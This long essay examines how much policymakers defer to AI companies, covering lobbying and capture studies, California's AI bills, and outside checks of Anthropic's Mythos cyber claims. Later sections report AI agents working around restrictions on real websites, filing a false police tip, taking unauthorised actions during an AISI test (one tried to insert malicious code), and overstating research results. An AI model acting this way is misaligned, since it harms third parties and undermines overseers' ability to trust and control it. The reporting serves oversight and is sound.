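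In the United States, the companies' authority doesn't come from the general public. If they have much of it, it comes from officials and the press. They may also benefit from trust in scientists, because a reader who trusts professors may not know that a particular professor also works for Google.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes distrust of AI brands as almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries. In Africa, South America and Asia, people who trust the brands outnumber those who distrust them by about 50 percentage points on average. A government in one of those regions could probably rely on company advice with less public objection, although people who trust a chatbot's brand may not trust the company's view of catastrophic risk.

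### Who gets to advise legislators

The US Senate subcommittee that heard Altman in May 2023 held three general hearings on AI rules that year, with three witnesses at each. Five of the nine witnesses came from companies (OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia), and the other four were academics. At the first hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer new rules for AI. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

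In September 2024 the same subcommittee invited four critics of the industry to testify. Three had worked for Google, Meta or OpenAI, and the fourth, Helen Toner, had sat on OpenAI's board. The senators evidently wanted criticism of the companies, but they still looked for it among former insiders. This is sensible if only insiders know the facts, but it also means that people can draw authority from their time at a company even after they turn against it.

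Thirteen witnesses before one subcommittee are too few to show whom Congress as a whole treats as experts. Counts of private meetings are larger, but most come from campaigners. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Officials have good reason to meet the firms that a law will regulate, and companies can afford more staff to attend. But these meetings alone would have given officials very little contact with academics.

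Lobbying has also grown. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in American politics, counted 458 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period, still far less than the $24 million Meta spent on all subjects in 2024.

People also move between companies and government. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the first AI Safety Summit as Britain's prime minister, took paid advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. A former prime minister brings a company contacts and prestige. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Researchers who make this move give the government knowledge it would otherwise have to take on trust, though they may also bring a company's outlook. Counts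 of such moves should separate the two directions, because hiring researchers from companies can make a government less dependent on them.

### What experts on AI policy report

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences American rules on general-purpose AI, and counted how many named each channel of influence.

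| Channel of influence | Experts who named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influencing which problems policymakers take up) | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (influencing what researchers study and conclude) | 10 |
| Information management (influencing what policymakers learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Cultural capture through status is the kind of capture closest to epistemic authority. The law professor James Kwak developed the idea to explain why financial regulators were lenient with banks before the 2008 crisis. Regulators may adopt the views of people they consider successful and clever, even without a bribe or a threat. A senator who asks a chief executive to help choose the regulator might be an example, though the request may not be serious.

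The experts worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. The last could happen even when a company sincerely supports strict rules, because its push for tough controls on biological weapons, for example, could keep discrimination or fraud off the agenda.

The 17 interviews help identify the channels but are a poor basis for ranking them. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, ten mentions would be consistent with anywhere from about a third to four-fifths of all such experts naming academic capture, so a channel with ten mentions can't be ranked above one with nine. Experts can also name a channel that rarely works, and people who agree to an interview about industry influence may be unusually worried about it. Wei and colleagues themselves describe industry participation as an important part of policymaking.

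### Twenty-seven mechanisms in a hundred articles

Birhane and colleagues looked more broadly, listing 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, political donations, staff moves and hype. Two people read each of 100 news articles and recorded which mechanisms appeared in it. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

The results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that experts had built up because the stories concerned regulation and capture, so it isn't surprising that all 25 contained some form of capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the EU's negotiations over its AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, and staff moves appeared in 24% and 5%. Since lobbying often happens in private, the 3% could easily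 be too low.

The categories also required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which corrects oversights but doesn't show that another pair would reach the same result.

Some of the mechanisms aren't capture in the ordinary sense. Apart from those concerned with public discussion, the most common mechanism was disregard for existing law, such as privacy or competition law. A heavy fine for breaking competition law suggests that the regulator is doing its job.

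Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and that it can't show whether any mechanism changed a regulation. They also urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They may be right, but they would need other evidence to show it.

The study is more useful on the arguments in the articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. A rarer argument was that lawmakers don't understand the technology and companies are better placed to find its problems, which is the most direct claim to expertise. At least in these articles, the case against regulation rested mainly on innovation, red tape, national interest and competitiveness. A legislator can accept that case without believing that AI companies have special knowledge of risk.

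Political donations can also influence legislators who don't regard the companies as experts. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. A legislator who votes against a bill for fear that the group will spend against them isn't deferring to anyone's expertise. Counting all 27 mechanisms as epistemic authority may therefore make the companies' authority look larger than it is.

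### When companies disagreed or lost

If AI companies had captured policy, most bills they opposed would probably fail. Two bills by California state senator Scott Wiener allow a rough test.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main idea | Safety tests and legal liability for catastrophic harm | Publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed it |
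| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked for companies that followed certain federal or EU commitments to count as complying |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it |
| Result | Passed, then vetoed | Became law |

SB 1047 divided almost every group that might count as experts. Anthropic objected that the first version would let the state punish companies before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted several of the changes Anthropic proposed, and in August 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked the governor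 to sign it, including some from companies that wanted a veto.

A legislator who wanted to defer to the experts would have had to decide which ones, even within a single company, where the executives' position could differ from the researchers' opinion.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins over the objections of most large AI companies, which suggests that the companies did not control it. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Most of the companies wanted the veto, and some independent critics had made similar arguments. Newsom could have vetoed the bill because of the arguments, the companies' importance to California's economy, or both.

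Newsom asked Li and two other scholars to lead a group advising on better rules. This looks like a turn from companies to universities, though Li had also just founded an AI company. The group's final report, in June 2025, favoured more openness from developers and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener used it to revise SB 53, and Newsom signed that bill exactly a year after vetoing the first.

SB 53 was a minor defeat for the companies that wanted no state law, because part of it required leading developers to keep publishing safety frameworks, as they had already chosen to do. An earlier version would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Companies can fail to prevent a law and still have a large influence on what it contains, which fits the emphasis on agenda-setting among the experts Wei and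 colleagues interviewed.

The companies have lost more heavily elsewhere. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Several large technology companies had wanted the ban, but Amodei had publicly opposed it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the companies some of what the Senate had refused them. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation.

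These cases rule out the simplest version of the capture theory, in which a united industry gets whatever it wants, but companies could still have captured a particular office or got their way on a particular clause. The cases are also a small sample of well-publicised fights. The sample would miss any case in which a company persuaded an official never to propose a bill, because there would be no vote to count.

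### How to tell advice from capture

Officials who follow a company's advice may simply have received good advice. Company engineers can point out that a definition would cover the wrong models, or that nobody could carry out a required test, so refusing to listen to them would produce worse laws. Officials also sometimes have to act on company warnings before anyone else has had time to check them, as they did in 2026 after Anthropic's announcements about Claude Mythos Preview.

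In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed a demanding standard of proof for claims of regulatory capture. Someone who alleges capture should set out what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to plausibly cause it. Most evidence about AI policy, such as meetings, donations and job moves, shows only the industry's effort, but a company would make the same effort to correct an honest mistake in a bill.

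Researchers could learn more by studying the changes that companies propose to a bill. Suppose companies propose 100 amendments, independent specialists who don't know where the amendments came from judge 70 sound and 30 unsound, and legislators accept 75.

| Legislators' choices | Sound amendments accepted (of 70) | Unsound amendments accepted (of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with good advice | 70 | 5 | 75 |
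| Consistent with capture | 45 | 30 | 75 |

The companies would have 75 successes in both cases, but the cases differ in what happens to bad proposals. The evidence of capture would be even stronger if legislators rejected equally unsound amendments from universities and charities, since that would rule out ordinary carelessness.

The test works less well for amendments that mix science with policy, as many of the questions Jasanoff studied did. One such amendment removed audits from SB 53. Newsom's advisers had stressed the value of outside assessment, so the removal is some evidence of capture. But there were few qualified auditors in 2025, and a legislator might reasonably have doubted that there would be enough by 2030. To tell which consideration mattered, an investigator would want to know who asked for the change, what reason they gave, and whether anyone in the legislature checked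 that reason with someone who didn't work for an AI company.

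## Company risk claims checked by outsiders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. It said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could work out how to exploit them. Outsiders have since checked several parts of this claim, so the episode shows fairly well how much of a company's warning others can verify.

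Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave its Mythos model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, wrote that restricting access sounded necessary. But the restriction left most experts unable to test the model, and Anthropic couldn't offer them much proof of its claims. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, 99% of the flaws the model had found still had no fix, so publishing the details would have helped attackers.

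### How finance officials reacted

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of America's largest banks to warn them about Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). A week later Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world" open, as Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reported. Mythos also dominated officials' discussions at that month's International Monetary Fund and World Bank meetings, which they had expected to focus on conflict in the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

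This is among the clearest cases of epistemic authority on the public record. Bessent and Powell called the banks in before the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had published its test. They may have seen more evidence than the public had, because Anthropic had briefed US officials privately, but that evidence also came from the company. Bailey also asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, the international group of financial regulators he chairs, according to the law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

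Acting on the warning was still sensible. If it was a false alarm, the banks would lose some staff time checking their defences, but ignoring a real danger could have harmed them far more. On 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England concluded that British finance was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Bailey was still worried in August, when he wrote to the G20 governments that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk, according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026).

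Security experts disagreed about the announcement. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that Anthropic had published no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. In comments carried by AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf added that withholding the model made Anthropic look responsible while stopping experts from checking its claims. Another expert, Henry Ajder, thought the claims looked substantial.

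Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that many colleagues saw Mythos as "pretty much more of the same". He also pointed out that security vendors and companies' own security chiefs have a reason to stress the worst case. Anthropic's warning about Mythos should have worried officials less if the company would readily have said the same about a less dangerous model, but nobody outside Anthropic could know whether it would have.

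### What the AI Security Institute found

AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and tested it in two ways. In "capture-the-flag" tasks, a model has to find hidden data by exploiting a weakness in a test system. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran it on a simulated company network, where gaining full control requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts.

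Some weeks later, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Company network, full completions | Company network, average steps out of 32 | Industrial control system, full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
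| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. Three successes in ten are compatible with true success rates from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The results on the industrial system are better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that simulation before.

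The tests confirmed that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone directed it to and gave it access. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to a striker scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Large banks presumably have better defences than AISI's simulation, so the test didn't show whether the model could successfully attack them, which was the danger that had alarmed finance officials most.

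### How many of the flaws were real

In May Anthropic answered part of Khlaaf's objection with *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave figures for a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked a sample of the flaws the model rated as serious. Later figures come from the people who maintain the software.

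| Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software | It rated 6,202 as high or critical severity |
| Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic | 1,752 of those 6,202 | 1,587 were real (90.6%), and 1,094 were high or critical (62.4%) |
| Software maintainers | Flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3% |
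| The curl project's security team | Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl | One was a vulnerability, of low severity |

Most of the checked flaws were real, but the model's severity ratings were too high. Anthropic extrapolated from the sample that about 3,900 of the flaws it had already found in open-source software would prove to be of high or critical severity. The estimate is fair if the 1,752 checked flaws were typical of the rest, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the update how it chose them.

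The model did much worse on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *curl up 2026 summary*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), said that three of the five vulnerabilities the model reported were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. It also described about twenty other bugs well, with few false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". Curl was an unusually hard target, though, because developers had already fixed 200 to 300 problems that other AI tools had found over the previous eight to ten months. Five findings in one such program are weak evidence of the model's accuracy elsewhere.

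About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software vulnerabilities, checked Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The ledger listed 2,736 of 26,153 findings. Maintainers had fixed 202, the ledger marked 245 as withdrawn, and most of the others were still open. Garrity took the number of withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of the flaws were real.

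The ledger doesn't yet show whether Anthropic's claim was accurate, because some reports are still open. If all the open reports turn out to be real, about 91% of the listed findings will have been real, close to what Anthropic claimed. If they turn out like the resolved ones, about 45% will have been. The resolved reports may not be typical, because a maintainer can reject a bad report faster than fix a real flaw. Anthropic had also sent some reports unchecked at maintainers' request, so the reports in the ledger may be less accurate than those in the sample the security firms checked. The number of fixes is also uncertain, because Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 and its ledger showed 202.

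In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it odd that almost nothing had been patched by May and objected to Anthropic's "trust us" approach. Patching was slow because people have to confirm each flaw and write a fix, and many of them are volunteers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* also describes checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck. His objection to the "trust us" approach is stronger, because Anthropic could have published more about its sampling without revealing any unpatched flaws.

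False-positive rates matter more for judging the model's usefulness than its danger. A maintainer who gets ten reports has to examine all ten, but an attacker needs only one real flaw. If the attacker can test the reports with little effort, a model that is wrong half the time could still be dangerous.

### Whether Mythos was ahead of other models

Khlaaf had also asked how Mythos compared with existing tools. The security firm XBOW tested it and called it "a major advance", according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Mythos missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6. It was weaker at tasks that required judgement, and XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better for less money. Anthropic's May update quoted XBOW's praise for the model's precision but not its cost comparison.

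Tests by XBOW and AISI contradict Schneier's claim that Mythos was "just not" better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. But Mythos's lead was brief or small on some measures. GPT-5.5 soon equalled the first Mythos result on AISI's company network, and Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than the AI tools curl already used. Logan Graham of Anthropic predicted that within a year Mythos would probably look "quite dumb" beside newer models.

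People disagreed partly because they compared Mythos with different baselines. It was a sizeable but not astonishing improvement on the best models of a month earlier. Two years earlier, according to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Someone who expected rapid progress could honestly call Mythos more of the same, while a central banker who hadn't followed the field could find it alarming.

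Outsiders have confirmed that the model could find real flaws in important software and attack weakly defended networks. They haven't confirmed that it could break into well-defended ones, or that its public release would have caused severe harm. The claim about harm is nearly impossible to test, because Anthropic didn't release the model. The writer Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' own claims. Doing so in April would have meant missing a real advance, although the model did rate too many flaws as serious.

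In April the government had acted on Anthropic's judgement that a model was dangerous, but in June it overruled Anthropic's judgement that another was safe enough to sell. By 10 June the company had released Claude Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, which forced Anthropic to disable both for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. It restored access to Fable 5 about two weeks later (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The public had no better way to check the government's reasons in June than it had to check Anthropic's in April.

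### What outsiders test and what only developers know

Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, but anyone can test a model sold to the public. Reuel and colleagues compared developers' release reports with later sources on seven social impacts, such as bias, privacy and environmental effects. Of the 248 later sources, 211 were entirely by third parties, 17 were by developers, and 20 were by developers who tested both their own and others' models.

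Reuel and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on each subject. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the results properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third parties' evaluations averaged 2.64.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for papers on each subject, so they included only papers that had something to report, while a developer's release report got a zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how much the testers disclosed, so a detailed report of a bad test can score well.

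The decline in reporting within companies is harder to explain away, because these developers evidently knew how to report more. Meta described its tests for bias in detail when it released its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one, and reporting by Google and Anthropic declined similarly. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said of bias that "given the current political climate", it was "something we downplay". Another said that companies left out their environmental impact because they didn't want to look bad.

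Outsiders can test a model for bias or offensive content by giving it prompts and examining the answers, but this doesn't show them how many people labelled the training data, in which countries, or what they earned. Only 8% of the developers' reports covered the work of preparing data and moderating content, and outsiders added almost nothing. Outsiders can estimate energy use only if they know how much computing the model took and where it was done, and one interviewee said that some computing providers wouldn't even reveal a data centre's zip code.

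Outsiders also focus on testing well-known models, mostly American ones, followed by Chinese ones. A lesser-known model may have no reported problems only because nobody has tested it.

### Three disputes over measurement

Even when outsiders can test a company's product, the company may say the test measured the wrong thing. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, testers working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. Of the answers given in October, 14% were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

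Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for software developers. The objection was reasonable, since most voters use the website or app, but the non-profit said it had got comparable results on the web version, which makes the objection much less convincing. The outsiders had an advantage here because election officials publish the correct answers, so anyone can put the same questions to the public chatbot and check its replies. Microsoft didn't raise a similar objection to its result and said it had improved Copilot's answers.

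Outsiders can't settle the second dispute, over how much computing power Anthropic uses to train its models, because they have to estimate it from indirect clues. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

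If Kaplan is right, outsiders may also have underestimated how fast training methods are improving. For example, they might think a company's models improved as much as they would have with 24 times as much computing, and attribute this to four times as much computing and methods six times as efficient. If computing had only doubled, the methods must have become twelve times as efficient. This error would occur only if outsiders had overestimated the computing used for later models by a larger factor than for earlier ones, because overestimating every model by the same factor would leave their estimate of growth correct.

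California's SB 53 also uses the figure of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, so Anthropic has an interest in people believing that its models fall below it. Kaplan's statement weakens the case for judging models by computing power at all, since it implies that a company can reach the frontier with less than the law's threshold. Neither point shows that he is wrong. An auditor could check the training records without publishing them, but for now outsiders can rely only on what Anthropic says.

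The third dispute is over how much AI research AI can do. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Epoch AI, a research group, had published a much less impressive result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

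These results are compatible, because completing an afternoon's task is much easier than inventing a method. Each has a weakness that the other avoids. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate could rise because they learned what the agents were good at. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If those were the only two kinds of task, moving from an even split to three-quarters monitoring would raise the overall rate from 52% to about 66%, even if the agents didn't improve.

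Epoch AI chose its own task, but it tested only one invention and could use only models available to it. Two newer models did better, though they already had information about the method. In an earlier outside study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. OpenAI's figures are the best available on routine work inside the company, but they are poor evidence that AI can do original research.

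### Who sets the terms of a test

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme. Several of its partners, including Amazon and Google, had also invested in the company. They had little reason to criticise the model in public, although they probably wouldn't have spent their engineers' time on a tool that didn't work.

Stenberg signed a contract for access and waited weeks, but never received it. Someone else eventually scanned curl and sent the results. Stenberg was free to publish a harsh verdict but hadn't chosen the method and couldn't repeat the test, so the arrangement met only part of the standard for independence that Adan and colleagues proposed.

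Even after a public release, outside testers may not be able to measure a model's full capabilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. These restrictions have a safety purpose, since a filter can't easily distinguish a tester from an attacker. Fable 5 also had a hidden limit, which is harder to defend because testers will mistake the limited performance for the model's own. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2026) reported that Anthropic had secretly restricted the model's use for AI research, then reversed the policy after researchers accused the company of sabotage.

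Companies can also run tests that outsiders can't reproduce. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some of the headline results depended on Anthropic's own testing systems or on large computing budgets. Simula added that this was common in the industry. It also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did about how its models compared with others and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

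Outside evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, the group's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI's contract had kept it from revealing this earlier, so some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Readers of the first FrontierMath results couldn't take the funding into account either, though Epoch AI's later criticism of the companies suggests that the money didn't secure its loyalty. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits.

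A company that reviews a draft can correct mistakes and remove dangerous details, but it can also block a conclusion. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the test, and that none of METR's other published reports had needed this. The terms resembled Ethyl's right to approve the Bureau of Mines' manuscripts on leaded petrol, although METR told its readers about them.

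Many outside testers' findings reach the public only through the company's own summary. The day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, it corrected the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. This may have been a simple mix-up between drafts, and Anthropic recorded the change openly. If testers can publish their own reports, readers can catch such errors without waiting for the company to correct them.

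Researchers can test a public model without an invitation, but companies' terms of use often forbid the behaviour they need to study. A company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Deciding who qualifies is hard because an attacker can also claim to be doing research. If the company decides, it can exclude its critics, so the proposal would let independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers.

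Legal protection wouldn't pay for the work. *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025* (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2025) describes shrinking funds, blocked access to data, and personal and professional risks for researchers across the technology field. The coalition exists to defend such researchers, so it has an interest in stressing their difficulties, but the cases above clearly show AI companies' control over access.

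### Staff who talk to outsiders

Outside testers often need a company's employees to tell them what to look for. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after Vox reported them in 2024. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation.

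On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

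The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have a duty to talk to an outside tester and still share something the company has a right to protect, such as a security weakness or a customer's data. A company can also enforce a genuine rule selectively against people who embarrass it. To decide between the two accounts, an investigator would need to know what the researchers shared, what their instructions allowed, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same, none of which is public.

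Two weeks after the dismissals, METR published criticisms of OpenAI's internal oversight, based on several weeks of work with deep access to the company's systems. This is some evidence that OpenAI wasn't trying to hide its problems from METR, although OpenAI had agreed to the work before the dismissals. Whichever account is right, other employees who aren't sure what the rules allow will probably tell outside testers less.

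### Problems that only the company could find

Also on 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Almost nobody else could have found this problem. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

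The websites' owners might have noticed strange activity, but only Anthropic had the records showing that it came from Claude and what task Claude had been trying to complete. Anthropic was also the only one with records of some problems with Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before employees could use the model widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only after they had started using it that way.

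An outside tester with enough access can find similar problems, but only in its own tests. In late July AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

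AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the result doesn't show how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use. AISI also admitted that it hadn't monitored the agents closely enough, a mistake that the companies it checks can also make, and said it would ask METR to review the incident.

Anthropic's disclosure was unflattering, which makes it more credible. But outsiders can't tell from it how many incidents Anthropic missed, because they don't know how thoroughly the company searched its records. In one incident it did find, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police received the tip, which ended up in spam, but they had no indication that an AI model had written it. They later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident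 "unacceptable".

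## What laws and agreements take from the companies

California's AI safety law is mainly about deaths, injuries and catastrophes, so a false tip to the police is too minor for a company to have to report. Legislators set that limit, but they left many other decisions about AI risk to the companies.

How far a law relies on a company's judgement depends on who names the risks, who sets the thresholds for acting on them, who runs the tests, who sees the raw results and who can stop a release. A legislature can keep some of these powers for the government and leave the rest to the company.

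### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator more power than any of the American state laws. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in California's law. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

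A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. According to *The Week in AI Governance*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral agreed to sign, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act but must find another way to show that it does.

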